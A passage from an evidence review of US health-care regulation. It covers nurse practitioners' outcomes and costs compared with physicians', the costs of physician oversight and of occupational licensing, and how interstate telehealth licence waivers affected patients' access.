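The NPs behaved like clinicians who were less sure of the diagnosis. They requested formal consultations 11 per cent more often and ordered more X-rays and probably more CT scans. They prescribed opioids less often, and giving an opioid needlessly is a worse mistake than withholding one. They also seem to have prescribed antibiotics more often, where the worse mistake may be failing to treat. Even so, more of their patients came back with infections.

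One would expect the harm to be greatest among the sickest patients. The table shows the effect of seeing an NP instead of a physician, with patients divided into quarters by how many other illnesses they had. Chance could explain the starred figures.

| Other illnesses | Time in department | Cost of emergency care | Preventable hospitalisations per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | +4%* | +3%* | +5.6 |
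| Second quarter | +6%* | +7% | +4.4 |
| Third quarter | +12% | +8% | +2.5* |
| Most | +28% | +12% | −5.1* |

Time and money follow the expected pattern, but preventable hospitalisations follow the opposite one. Among patients with the most dangerous diagnoses, such as heart failure, NPs admitted far more people to hospital at the first visit, and those patients had fewer preventable hospitalisations afterwards. Chan and Chen suggest that the extra care made up for the NPs' lower skill. That would also explain the top row. An NP who recognises a hard case can order a scan, call a specialist or admit the patient. When a case looks easy, the NP spends about as much time and money on it as a physician would, but without a physician's training.

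The usual advice to give NPs the simple cases may cost the VHA least but harm patients' health most. Chan and Chen estimate that moving a quarter of all VHA emergency patients from physicians to NPs would add $197 million a year in medical costs, or $129 million after the saving on wages. If the quarter consisted of the least complex patients, the net cost would be only $29 million. These estimates include $19,220 for each preventable hospitalisation, the average cost of a VHA hospital stay, but nothing for what the patient goes through during a week in hospital.

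The totals are also less certain than the visit-level results. The range around the $197 million runs from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. In 2022 the two main figures were $160 million and $74 million. The wage saving assumes that one NP can do the work of one physician, which Chan and Chen doubt.

Experience seems to have made the NPs faster and cheaper without making preventable hospitalisations rarer, at least over three years. With about 108 more earlier cases of the same diagnosis, roughly one standard deviation, the differences in length of stay and cost each fell by more than half, but the difference in preventable hospitalisations did not shrink.

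### Good and bad practitioners in both professions

The average difference between professions is a poor guide to how a particular NP compares with a particular physician. Chan and Chen estimated how much each practitioner added to the total cost of a case, including emergency care, admission and any preventable hospitalisation. NPs added 6.7 per cent more than physicians on average. But practitioners one standard deviation costlier than their profession's average added 21 per cent among physicians and 22 per cent among NPs.

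Suppose both professions follow bell curves with those spreads. The difference between a random NP and a random physician then has an average of 0.067 and a standard deviation of

√(0.21² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.30,

so the average gap is less than a quarter of the typical variation, and the NP would be the cheaper of the two about 41 per cent of the time. Chan and Chen did not assume bell curves, and their figure is 38 per cent. It falls to 28 per cent if the average gap for all patients is twice as large as the one they measured, which is possible because their method mostly captures healthier patients. "Outperform" here means a lower total bill, which includes one kind of bad outcome but leaves out pain, disability and death.

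Patients cannot easily use this overlap when choosing a practitioner. Within each profession, the better practitioners did not earn more or receive harder cases, which suggests that even their employer did not know who they were, or did not act on it. Patients have the licence to go by, although it is a poor guide to quality.

### Shorter waits when no more physicians are available

Moving patients from physicians to NPs assumes that there are enough physicians. Chan and Chen also considered a department that cannot hire more physicians and adds NPs to its existing staff. Adding enough NPs to cut the average wait by 30 minutes would lengthen the stay that follows by 10 minutes, so a patient would leave about 20 minutes sooner. Medical spending would rise by $436 a patient, and the NPs' wages would bring the total added cost to about $480. About nine tenths of that cost would therefore come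 from extra tests, admissions and later hospital stays (four fifths in the paper's 2022 version). For the simplest quarter of patients, medical spending would rise by about $280 each.

In the VHA, the government would pay nearly all of this, and veterans would gain the 20 minutes. At $24 a minute, that is poor value for someone with a sprained wrist, but it could be excellent value for someone whose heart attack is going untreated in the waiting room. The calculation also holds the number of arrivals fixed, so it leaves out people who see a six-hour queue and go home, or who never set out because their last visit took all day.

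### Malpractice payments after states ended oversight

In *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm* (2023, published in a policy journal in 2024), Markowitz and Smith looked for more serious harm in a federal register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. They compared states that granted full practice authority between 1998 and 2019 with states that had not yet done so or never did. Because many states have only a handful of nurse practitioner cases a year, they compared proportional changes rather than absolute ones.

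Payments for NPs' mistakes were 22 per cent lower after the reform than they would otherwise have been, but chance could explain the difference. Given the standard error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 46 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent, so a large increase is unlikely. This result is more reassuring about NPs' care because lawyers who could no longer sue a supervising physician had more reason to pursue the NP, which would tend to raise payments. Payments also did not shift towards more serious injuries. Disciplinary reports about unsafe care did not detectably change, but they are so rare (fewer than one per state per year before the reform) that the true effect could be anything from a fall of 44 per cent to a doubling.

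Payments for physicians' mistakes fell by 21 to 24 per cent, or about 40 payments a year in each reforming state. Part of the reason is that a supervising physician may be liable for an NP's mistake without ever having met the patient. This can hardly explain the whole fall, because in a study of internists cited by Markowitz and Smith, failure to monitor subordinates, including nurses, accounted for only 13.5 per cent of paid claims. They suggest that physicians may also have changed how they practised or whom they treated.

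Malpractice payments are a coarse measure and could easily miss the kind of harm that Chan and Chen found. On their estimate, if an NP rather than a physician treated 1,000 emergency patients in a year, two or three more preventable hospitalisations would result. In 2005, the worst year on record, fewer than one advanced practice nurse in a thousand had a malpractice payment. Patients rarely sue over a three-day hospital stay for an infection that might have cleared up at home.

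### The American Medical Association's reading

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, uses Chan and Chen's study as central evidence in its campaign against independent practice. O'Reilly, in *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, a report on the AMA's website, presents the results alongside the clinical hours required in training, which are 10,000 to 16,000 for a physician and 500 to 720 for an NP. The same report says that the AMA will spend $1 million a year on its partnership to fight laws allowing independent practice. The AMA's *Summary of studies on scope of practice* (2025) calls the study a "true assessment" of NPs working without any physician involvement and says they had worse outcomes "especially when dealing with complex patients".

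The AMA is right that this study is stronger than most in the field. Earlier trials that randomly assigned patients to NPs or physicians were mostly too small to detect a difference of this size. But in the revised results, NPs' complex patients cost more without having detectably more preventable hospitalisations, and the clear increase in those hospitalisations is among the simplest cases. The NPs also had physicians available, because VHA emergency departments must have one on duty at all times, and they called in specialists more often than the physicians did. The AMA's brief also leaves out the overlap between the professions, though O'Reilly mentions it.

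The Cato Institute replies that the study compares the wrong people. The VHA does not require its NPs to hold a certificate in emergency care, and in a survey of NPs working in that field, 78 per cent had certificates in family practice. The institute also notes that the gap narrowed with experience. The objection about certificates is a good reason not to apply the results to a family clinic, but it is a weaker defence of full practice authority in general, because a law that lets any NP work alone in an emergency department will produce departments staffed much like the ones studied. In the revised study, experience did not narrow the gap in preventable hospitalisations.

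Chan and Chen did not test oversight, a point neither side dwells on. They compared independent NPs with physicians and had no supervised NPs in the comparison. They do cite work by Janet Currie and Jonathan Zhang, who found that NPs and physician assistants in VHA primary care, most of them supervised at the time, may have done no worse than physicians. Supervision may have closed the gap, or the gap may be smaller in primary care. Markowitz and Smith cite a more direct test by L. B. Smith, who found that ending oversight did not lead NPs in primary care to order more unnecessary scans or prescribe antibiotics inappropriately more often. Ahn's estimate for antibiotics was too imprecise to confirm or contradict this. So there is fair evidence that independent NPs in emergency care do somewhat worse than physicians, but very little that a collaborative practice agreement would have improved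 their performance.

### A worse visit or no visit

In an interview with Timothy Smith, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, also on the AMA's website, Chan separated two questions that the campaigners treat as one: what happens to a patient who sees an NP instead of a physician, and what happens to everyone's health when a state lets NPs practise independently. A patient in an emergency department will see somebody either way, but when a state changes its law, some of the people who visit an NP would otherwise have seen nobody.

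Let v_P be what a physician's visit is worth to a patient and v_N what an NP's visit is worth. Let s be the share of the NP's patients who would have gone without care, and suppose that the rest would have seen a physician at the same cost. The average gain per patient is

s·v_N + (1 − s)(v_N − v_P) = v_N − (1 − s)v_P,

which is positive whenever s is greater than 1 − v_N/v_P. If a physician's visit is worth $80, as it was to the people with the rash, and an NP's is worth $70, the threshold is 12.5 per cent. Of 100 patients, suppose that 20 would have gone without. They gain $70 each, or $1,400. The other 80 lose $10 each, or $800, and the group as a whole is $600 better off.

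In Chan and Chen's comparison, s, the share of new NP visits that are additional care, is zero, so any gap in skill between NPs and physicians counts as a loss. Ahn's estimates for people with several chronic conditions imply that s is around 90 per cent. On those figures, the reform would help even if NPs were much less skilled than physicians, provided that the extra visits are worth something. Ahn's patients did not rate their health higher afterwards, so the value of an NP visit, v_N, remains uncertain.

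The 80 patients in the example lose even if the total is positive. They already had a physician, and they are well insured or live near a large hospital. Some will choose an NP because the appointment is sooner, and the time saved may be worth more than $10 to them. The patients who lose most are those whom an employer or a triage desk sends to an NP without a shorter wait. Going by the VHA results, their health is most at risk when they have few other illnesses and the complaint looks minor, like a rash that turns out to be a serious reaction to a new drug.

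Hospitals have a reason to make that switch even when it costs more overall. Chan told Smith that a hospital paid for each service does not bear the full cost when a patient comes back, because an insurer pays for the second stay too. Such a hospital keeps what it saves on wages and may earn more from the extra tests.

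## Who gained and who lost income from physician oversight?

When a state requires a physician to oversee an NP, somebody has to pay for the physician's time. A hospital can assign the task to a physician it already employs. An NP who opens a clinic needs a collaborative practice agreement with an outside physician, who may charge for it.

### What an agreement costs

In *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, Martin and Alexander analysed a 2017 online survey of 8,701 advanced practice nurses in 29 states that restricted their practice. Four fifths of the nurses were NPs. Of the 6,271 who worked under an agreement, one in five said that they or their employer had to pay a physician a fee. According to the article's summary, the fees were often more than $6,000 a year and as much as $50,000.

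Few nurses paid that much themselves. Among those who paid out of pocket, the median charge was $650 to set up the agreement and $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, to maintain it. Only 96 people, about 1.5 per cent of those with an agreement, reported paying more than $500 a month. These figures leave out what employers paid.

Fees were most common in private practices run by advanced practice nurses, where 54 per cent reported one, compared with 18 per cent in large health systems and 10 per cent in physicians' practices. In rural areas 27 per cent reported a fee, compared with 17 per cent in urban areas. This gap narrowed but did not disappear when Martin and Alexander adjusted for the type of workplace and the physician's location.

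It is unclear what the fee pays for. Only half of the nurses spoke to their supervising physician in person at least once a month, and 57 per cent said that the physician reviewed their records. Experienced nurses were about as likely to be charged a fee as beginners, who presumably need more supervision. Martin and Alexander suspect that the fees mainly keep experienced nurses from opening clinics. But part of the fee may compensate the physician for being liable for a nurse's mistakes.

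The National Council of State Boards of Nursing designed the survey and employs both authors. In their *Journal of Nursing Regulation* article, they urge legislatures to remove the restrictions. The survey collected no data from physicians on what oversight costs them, and it cannot show what happens to anyone's income when a state abolishes the agreements.

### Why wages rise before care expands

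The person who hands over the fee may not be the one who bears it. Dillender and colleagues show this with a model of a primary care practice. In simplified notation, the most that the practice will pay an NP is

w = p(m_N − m_P/α).

Here p is the price of care, m_N is the amount of care that one more NP provides in a year, m_P is the amount that one more physician would provide, and α is the number of NPs a physician can oversee. Suppose an NP provides care worth $120,000 a year, a physician provides care worth $240,000, and one physician can oversee 20 NPs. Oversight then uses $12,000 of physician time per NP, which leaves $108,000 for the NP. The practice offers the NP $108,000 if it pays the physician itself and $120,000 if the NP has to pay the $12,000, so the NP keeps the same amount either way.

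Now suppose the state abolishes oversight, so the last term disappears. At the old wage, the practice makes $12,000 more on each NP, so it wants to hire another. But the district has only ten NPs, all of them employed, and training an eleventh takes years. The practice tries to hire one from a competitor for $112,000, the competitor offers $116,000, and the bidding continues until the wage reaches $120,000. Each of the ten NPs now earns $12,000 more and sees no more patients than before. Later, the higher wage persuades more nurses to train as NPs. As they qualify, patients get more appointments, practices compete on price, and NPs lose part of their raise.

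Some extra care can arrive sooner, because NPs may work longer hours and the physicians who oversaw the ten NPs regain a total of half a working year that they can spend on patients. They regain that time only if they were actually supervising. If they only signed a form, abolishing the fee just moves income from them to the NPs or the NPs' employers.

Dillender and colleagues tested these ideas in states that granted NPs full practice authority in the 2010s. They bought data with a grant from the Charles Koch Foundation, which favours lighter regulation. Starting two years after the reforms, employers advertised about 30 per cent more NP jobs, with no detectable fall in advertisements for physicians or other nurses. Full-time NPs' earnings rose by 6 per cent almost immediately, and the gain later reached about 7 per cent, or roughly $6,500 a year on average pay of $93,000.

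The number of NPs did not detectably rise. Dillender and colleagues reported no increase in employment in a 2022 draft, but after adding data on hours, they reported a mild increase in the version published in 2024. From the third year, NPs worked about 100 more hours a year, or 5 per cent, largely because part-timers went full time. The estimated shift into full-time work, 9 to 11 percentage points, looks too large, since only about 12 per cent of NPs worked part time to begin with. Still, the longer hours added to care, so the supply of NP labour was not completely fixed.

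The order of events fits the model less well. In the example, employers look for more staff and this raises wages, but NPs' pay rose about two years before job advertisements did. The end of fees can explain only a small part of the rise in pay. If fees had been $6,000 a year for one NP in five, abolishing them would free an average of $1,200 per NP, less than a fifth of the rise. Employers may also have paid more to keep NPs who could now leave to set up alone. Only about 3 per cent of NPs were self-employed, but the share rose by 1.8 percentage points from the second year and by 2.9 points after four years or more.

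New NPs probably gained less than experienced ones. Connecticut's reform still requires at least three years and 2,000 hours of work under a physician, and Virginia's more limited 2018 law required 9,000 hours. New NPs in such states may still pay for oversight. Employers may also hesitate to train someone who will soon be free to leave.

Job advertisements rose by similar proportions in counties with and without an official shortage of health professionals. Under the model, the rise should have been larger in shortage counties, because supervising physicians are harder to find there. But there were few additional NPs to hire, so clinics in shortage counties had to compete with better-supplied places for the same people. This competition may explain Ahn's finding that NPs per head rose in urban counties and fell in rural ones after the reforms.

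If newly trained NPs eventually bring wages down again, the gains should be smaller in states where NPs have been independent longer. *The impact of full practice authority on nurse practitioner compensation* (Tracy, Russell and colleagues, 2023) found no sign of this in a survey of 5,770 NPs. Those in full-practice states earned more, were more likely to own part of their practice and billed more visits under their own names. Their conditions of employment were better still where the law was at least ten years old. But the study compared states rather than tracking changes over time, and the states that reformed early may always have been better places for NPs to work.

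### Patients' bills and physicians' pay

Patients and insurers gain income from a reform only if prices fall. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) examined insurance claims for well-child visits, the routine check-ups of healthy children. They found that prices were 3 to 16 per cent higher under strict rules for NPs than where NPs were independent, because of the rules, with no evidence of a difference in quality or safety. Insurers pay much of the price, so families benefit from a reduction only if their premiums or their own charges also fall.

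For patients on Medicaid, the saving goes mainly to the taxpayer. Poghosyan and colleagues (2019), cited by Dillender and colleagues, found that relaxing the rules cut the cost of these patients' outpatient care by 17 per cent.

Some of the savings may have come out of physicians' incomes. Kleiner and colleagues found that NPs earned more and physicians earned less where NPs had more independence, which suggests that NPs were taking over some of the physicians' work. Dillender and colleagues, who studied later reforms, found no lasting effect on physicians' pay.

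The study's data could easily have missed a loss of income among physicians. The census survey it used does not separate family doctors from surgeons, and the study excluded the 29 per cent of physicians whose exact earnings the Census Bureau withholds because they are so high. If a few family doctors each lost $6,000 a year in fees, the average for all physicians would hardly change. The evidence that nurse practitioners gained is therefore stronger than the evidence about which physicians lost, or how much.

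### How workers can lose from their own licence

Physician oversight burdens one profession and may let another collect a fee, whereas an ordinary licence burdens and protects the same workers and can leave them worse off overall. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing reduces an occupation's surplus by 12 per cent, with workers bearing 70 per cent of the loss. The surplus is what the service is worth to consumers beyond its price, plus what the job is worth to workers beyond their next-best option. Out of every $100 of surplus, workers lose about $8 and consumers about $4.

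Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing raised hourly wages by 15 per cent and cut employment in the occupation by 29 per cent. Fewer people can enter, so those who do earn more, but they must first pay for training and go without earnings while they train. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that the higher earnings make up for 60 per cent of this cost. If the cost is $50,000, the licence adds $30,000 to later earnings, and the new worker is $20,000 worse off than if the state had required no licence.

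People who strongly prefer the work will enter despite the cost of a licence, and others will choose something else. Someone who expects to leave a trade in three years has little time to earn back that cost. Employment fell by about half in the groups of workers who change occupation most often and hardly at all in the groups who rarely do.

Consumers lose less because they value the service more when its price rises. For a $15 increase, they value it about $12 more, so they lose $3. The estimate is imprecise enough that they may have lost nothing. The workers' loss seems more certain, but Kleiner and Soltas infer it from the fall in employment. When they compared only similar occupations within the same state, that fall shrank to about 8 per cent and could be due to chance. The workers' share of the loss ranges from about 50 to 80 per cent, depending on how attached workers are to their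 occupations and how easily customers can switch to other services.

The 12 per cent is an average over occupations as different as electricians, opticians and security guards, and the effects of a particular licence may be much better or worse. *The Labor-Market Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws in Nursing* (Law and Marks, 2017) estimated the effects of licensing registered and practical nurses from differences in when states introduced it. The paper found that wages rose by 5 to 10 per cent and found no evidence that fewer people worked as nurses. By Kleiner and Soltas's reasoning, a licence that leaves employment unchanged does not make workers worse off.

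The 70–30 split is also weak evidence about physician oversight, because the main estimate leaves out professions that every state licenses. Ending oversight removes only a later cost that NPs or their employers pay, and leaves the NP's licence and the cost of training in place.

### Do safety concerns or lobbying produce these laws?

People already in a trade are often exempt from a new licence's training requirements, so they have a reason to campaign for a law that makes later entrants worse off. Legislators may also want to protect the public from dangerous work. To see which motive mattered, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues studied when states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020 (*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, 2025).

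They found support for both motives. States were more likely to license occupations in which a mistake could seriously harm a customer, and usually licensed them earlier. Over time, licensing also spread to occupations where the case for protecting consumers was weaker.

For nine occupations, including physicians, nurses, lawyers and accountants, Carollo and colleagues also collected the dates when practitioners founded state associations. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation was about 20 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The chance had not been rising unusually fast before the founding, which makes it more likely that the associations caused the increase. But practitioners may have organised when they saw that a law was likely to pass. Civil engineers, whose national society at first opposed licensing,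 were an exception.

In a separate test covering the years before 1940, Carollo and colleagues found that states were more likely to regulate an occupation when its native-born workers faced more predicted competition from immigrants. They predicted immigrant arrivals in each occupation from where earlier migrants from the same country had settled and which jobs those migrants held in other states. They did not use actual arrivals because local conditions might both attract immigrants and lead to new laws. Some of the laws shut immigrants out directly. Wisconsin's 1913 accountancy act, for example, required American citizenship, which protected local accountants from British ones.

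States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration rules with licences, which are stricter, and they seldom repealed a licence. If states adopted Friedman's proposal to replace licensing with certification, they would therefore face pressure to make the rules stricter again.

A professional association's support for a law is poor evidence of what the law will do. In the model that Carollo and colleagues use, practitioners gain when a licence keeps out competitors, and also when it improves the service and customers become willing to pay more. Carollo and colleagues also repeat a story from 1952, possibly invented, in which a trade's representatives answer "a little of each" when a governor asks whether they want to protect the public or create a monopoly.

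## Who was affected when states opened and closed telehealth across state lines?

Each American state regulates the treatment patients receive inside its borders, and a video call counts as treatment in the patient's state, wherever the clinician is. State medical boards all agree on this, according to the *Teleneurocritical Care (TeleNCC) Consensus Statement* by three societies of neurologists and neurosurgeons. The rule gives each board power over the people who treat its state's residents. If a Philadelphia dermatologist with a New Jersey licence misjudges a New Jersey patient's rash over video, New Jersey's board can discipline the dermatologist.

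Some patients of out-of-state physicians comply with the rule by driving across the state line, parking, and taking the call in the car. *Regulation and Compliance in Telemedicine* calls this the telemedicine parking lot. They make the drive to see the same physician on the same screen as they would at home.

### What each reform changed

*Healthcare across Boundaries*, by Zhou, Li and Burtch, reports that a physician who applies for a licence in a second state through the ordinary process usually waits four to twelve weeks and pays the state about $500. In California the wait can reach seven months. The wait and the fee are worthwhile for a physician with many patients in the other state, but hardly for one with only three.

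The pandemic waivers temporarily removed that cost. Some states recognised other states' licences automatically, while others issued temporary licences for telehealth only (Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022, *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits*). Many of the waivers began to lapse in mid-2021.

Under the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, a physician with a full licence in one member state can apply once for licences in the other member states they choose. The home state checks the physician's record and passes it to those states, and the licences arrive in 19 days on average. About 80 per cent of American physicians meet the requirements, but physicians whose home state has not joined cannot use the compact.

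Universal licence recognition can cover physicians from every state, but in *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, Oh and Kleiner (2025) describe two common limits. Iowa, Utah and Wyoming left physicians off the list of occupations they recognise. Arizona, Kansas and Mississippi included physicians but required them to live in the state. Arizona's rule therefore helps a physician who is moving to Phoenix, but not one who wants to treat a patient there from an office in Denver.

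### Who used it while it was open

Mehrotra and colleagues examined every telehealth visit in traditional Medicare in the first half of 2021, when almost all the waivers were still in force. Of the 8.4 million patients who used telehealth, 422,547 (5 per cent) saw a clinician in another state at least once.

Many of the affected patients lived close to a state border. A third of Medicare's telehealth patients lived in counties within 15 miles of another state, and they made 57 per cent of the out-of-state visits. In Washington, D.C., 38.5 per cent of telehealth visits crossed a border, nearly all to Maryland or Virginia. The figure was 1 per cent in California and 2 per cent in Texas, where most people live far from another state.

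Rural residents made up 34 per cent of the patients who used out-of-state telehealth and 21 per cent of those whose telehealth stayed within their state. Out-of-state visits were also less common in the counties with the most physicians per head. Patients seem to have looked elsewhere partly because their own area lacked the specialist they needed. The out-of-state share was about 4 per cent for primary care, 10 per cent for cancer and 13 per cent for assessments related to organ transplants.

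The waivers mostly let people who already crossed state lines for care get some of it from home. In 63 per cent of the out-of-state visits, the patient had seen the same clinician in person within about the previous two years. Among people living within five miles of a border, 10.5 per cent of in-person visits were out of state, almost the same as the 11.4 per cent of telehealth visits. The University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Doctors across state borders*, which also draws on Medicare records, reports that the vast majority of interstate telehealth visits in 2020 were between patients and clinicians who already knew each other, and that 64 per cent joined neighbouring states. The number of these visits rose steeply during the pandemic, but their share of all telehealth hardly changed.

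This saved some of them a great deal of travel. The Michigan team found that 18 per cent of rural residents crossed a state line for care of either kind, compared with 13 per cent of other people. In *Cross-State Travel for Cancer Care and Implications for Telehealth Reciprocity*, Moen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that among Medicare patients with cancer, 19 per cent of those in isolated rural areas left their state for surgery and 17 per cent for radiation therapy, compared with 8 and 6 per cent of urban patients. Surgery has to be done in person, but a surgeon can often discuss results or check on recovery by video.

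Home addresses probably understate how many people the licence rule affects. Shah, Mehrotra and Bressman (2025), in *Prevalence of interstate telehealth comparing internet protocol and home address*, used internet addresses to locate patients during 150,343 primary care visits at one health system. They found that 19.2 per cent of the visits were out of state, compared with 10.1 per cent when judged by home address. The health system sits where three states meet, so the national figure is surely lower, but the gap shows how often people call their usual doctor while away for work, study or family. Patients who called from more than one state were younger and more often Black. The waiver mainly helped them by letting them keep one doctor as they travelled between states.

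### When the waivers ended, patients dropped out

After a state's licensure waiver expired, a patient whose physician wasn't licensed there could travel to the physician's office, find someone nearer or go without care. In *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships*, Bressman, Werner and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that patients travelled, using claims from Elevance Health, a large insurer, in eight states. Colorado, Maine and Wisconsin let their waivers expire in mid-2021, while California, Georgia, Indiana, New Hampshire and New York kept theirs until at least June 2022.

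The researchers identified 45,087 patients who had seen an out-of-state clinician at least twice, including once by telehealth, between March 2020 and April 2021. Some patients had more than one such clinician, so there were 55,845 patient-clinician pairs. The researchers checked whether each pair had another visit between July 2021 and June 2022, adjusting for differences such as the patient's age, the distance between patient and clinician, and the number of earlier visits.

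Where waivers had expired, the odds of another visit were 24 per cent lower. Odds are the number of pairs that met again divided by the number that did not, so this does not mean that 24 per cent of patients dropped out. Suppose that 50 of every 100 pairs would have met again under a waiver, which is odds of 1. Multiplying by 0.76 gives odds of 0.76, or about 43 pairs in 100. Seven pairs have stopped meeting. For an odds ratio r below 1, the largest fall that any starting rate can produce is

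(1 − √r)/(1 + √r),

which for 0.76 is also about 7 in 100. The table applies this formula to the main results.

| Pairs and type of visit | Odds ratio (95 per cent range) | Largest possible fall per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, any visit | 0.76 (0.72–0.80) | 7 |
| All pairs, telehealth visit | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) | 3 |
| All pairs, in-person visit | 0.73 (0.68–0.77) | 8 |
| Under 60 miles apart, any visit | 0.90 (0.80–1.01) | 3 |
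| 60 to 200 miles apart, any visit | 0.92 (0.80–1.07) | 2 |
| Over 200 miles apart, any visit | 0.65 (0.61–0.71) | 11 |
| Two or three earlier visits, any visit | 0.86 (0.80–0.92) | 4 |
| Four or more earlier visits, any visit | 0.65 (0.60–0.71) | 11 |
| Mental health clinician, any visit | 1.09 (0.91–1.30) | No fall |
| Clinician licensed in patient's state, any visit | 1.00 (0.75–1.34) | No fall |

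Patients were still allowed to visit the physician's office after a waiver expired, but in-person visits fell. Bressman and colleagues conclude that patients tended to stop seeing the physician altogether rather than replace video calls with trips, and that this was clearest when the two were more than 200 miles apart. Patients who had seen the physician most often were also among the most likely to stop, so the losses extended beyond people who had tried a distant physician once or twice.

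We would expect this effect of distance, given the costs. The insured person with the rash pays $20 for a visit worth $80. A video visit also takes $10 worth of time, which leaves a net benefit of $50. If the waiver ends and the office is just over the border, the trip might take $40 worth of time, and the person still goes, for a net benefit of $20. If the office is 300 miles away and the trip costs $200, the person doesn't go. Ending the waiver therefore loses a patient near the border $30 and a distant patient $50, unless the distant patient can find a good doctor nearby.

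Most telehealth studies count visits while access is open. Bressman and colleagues followed particular patients after access closed and looked for the most obvious substitute, an in-person visit to a clinician the patient already knew. This study is the best available evidence on what patients do instead when they lose access, and therefore on what people might do if a rule closed their access to AI.

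The study tracked visits only to the original clinician, so it shows that patients seldom followed their doctor across the state line, but not how many went without care. A patient in Maine who stopped seeing a cardiologist in Boston may have found one in Portland, or may have had no cardiologist at all.

Oddly, in-person visits fell more than telehealth visits, although the law had changed only for telehealth. Perhaps video calls often lead to examinations in the office, so losing the calls also means losing the examinations. But the two groups of states may also have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. In the states where waivers expired, 60 per cent of pairs lived more than 500 miles apart, compared with 40 per cent in the others. The study compared the two groups after the expiry and did not measure how each had changed, so lasting differences between the states could bias its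 results more than those of a difference-in-differences study.

The expiry changed nothing for clinicians who already held a licence in the patient's state, so they offer a partial check. Their patients showed no drop, as expected. But the check is weak, because there were only 3,738 such clinician-patient pairs and the plausible range for their result includes the 0.76 found overall.

Some out-of-state telehealth continued after it became unlawful. Bressman and colleagues suggest that many clinicians did not know the rules had changed, and Shah and colleagues note that the duty to verify a patient's location is rarely enforced. More patients would probably have lost access if people had followed the rules more strictly.

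### Opening the border permanently

Oh and Kleiner studied the opposite change. Between 2019 and 2021, Idaho, Montana and South Dakota began to recognise physicians' licences from every state. Oh and Kleiner compared them with eight states that did not, using a federal telephone survey of adults from 2018 to 2023. All eleven states had joined the compact in 2015, so the comparison shows what universal recognition added to it.

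After the change, more people aged 25 to 64 said they had a personal doctor, a rise of 5.5 percentage points in the simplest version of the analysis. Fewer people said they had gone without seeing a doctor because of the cost. This result is less certain because it was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in the simplest one, where the fall was 0.6 points. Routine check-ups did not clearly increase in the main analysis.

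The increase in people having a personal doctor was clearest among those aged 45 to 64, who need more care than younger adults. People aged 65 to 79 also became more likely to have a personal doctor, but there was no detectable change in how many skipped care because of cost. Medicare already pays much of their bill, so a change in cost was less likely to show.

The extra care seems to have come from physicians who stayed where they were. Oh and Kleiner found no increase in the number of physicians per resident living or working mainly in the three states. They found more physicians practising in two or more states, though the increase was statistically significant only in some periods. They point to clauses in many physicians' contracts that forbid work for another employer within, say, 50 miles. A physician with such a clause who wants extra hours has to find them further away, by travelling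 or by video.

If recognition works that way, a residency requirement should cancel its effect, because the requirement excludes everyone who has not moved. Oh and Kleiner tested this with the states that joined the compact in 2016. They compared Arizona, Kansas, Mississippi and New Hampshire, which recognised physicians' licences, with Connecticut and Colorado, which did not, and found no clear effect on any of their three measures. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because New Hampshire had no residency requirement and, with only two states for comparison, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

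The main finding has a similar weakness, because it rests on three thinly populated states. Anything else that improved access in Idaho, Montana and South Dakota around the same time could look like an effect of the law. Oh and Kleiner ruled out some other explanations. The gains remained when they compared the three states only with Iowa, Utah and Wyoming, nearby states that adopted universal recognition for other occupations. The gains also remained among insured people with incomes too high for Medicaid, so an expansion of that programme is an unlikely cause.

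But some of the survey measures, including skipped care among people aged 45 to 64, had already begun to differ before the laws took effect. The 5.5-point gain is also surprisingly large. About a quarter of adults in the states that adopted recognition had no personal doctor in early 2018, so the gain would mean that roughly one in five of them found one, mostly because of a modest increase in physicians working across state lines. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The survey also did not cover the quality of care or what people paid, and Oh and Kleiner could not say whether poorer patients gained.

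### Small effects for new patients

Other studies suggest that easing the rules did more for patients who already had a clinician than for people looking for one. *Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers* (Koumpias, Fleming and Lin, 2024) covers about two million privately insured people in three metropolitan areas that straddle state borders, around Chicago, St. Louis and Davenport, Iowa. All five states waived their licence rules in 2020. Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and Wisconsin also dropped a rule that patient and clinician must have a relationship before using telehealth, while Illinois kept it.

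Dropping the second rule was meant to help new patients, but it had no detectable effect on them. Among existing patients, a larger share of out-of-state mental health visits moved online. Out-of-state telehealth did not detectably grow as a share of all mental health visits.

After states waived their licence rules, out-of-state telehealth's share of mental health visits rose by less than one percentage point, a 1,680 per cent increase from a starting share of 0.05 per cent. It is hard to say how much of this rise the waivers caused, because every state introduced them at about the same time, just as the pandemic was pushing all kinds of care online. The sample also included only people who had seen a mental health clinician in person in 2019 and who caught COVID-19, so it left out people who had never managed to find a therapist and who might have had the most to gain.

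In Medicare, telehealth did not bring many people from rural areas or counties without a psychiatrist into mental health care. *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location* (Jorem, Wilcock and colleagues, 2026) compared specialists who had moved almost entirely online by 2021 with those who still saw most patients in person. By 2023, the share of visits with rural patients had grown by 0.9 percentage points more in the online group than in the other group. For patients in counties without a psychiatrist, the difference was 0.1 points and could be due to chance.

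The online specialists' share of visits with patients in other states grew by about one percentage point more, but most of that came from patients who had moved away and kept their therapist. The online specialists also took on relatively fewer new patients. Therapists have limited hours, so if telehealth helps current patients stay longer, fewer places open up for others. The study examined telehealth in general, not a change in licensing, but it suggests that a licence waiver adds little when the clinicians it admits have no room for new patients.

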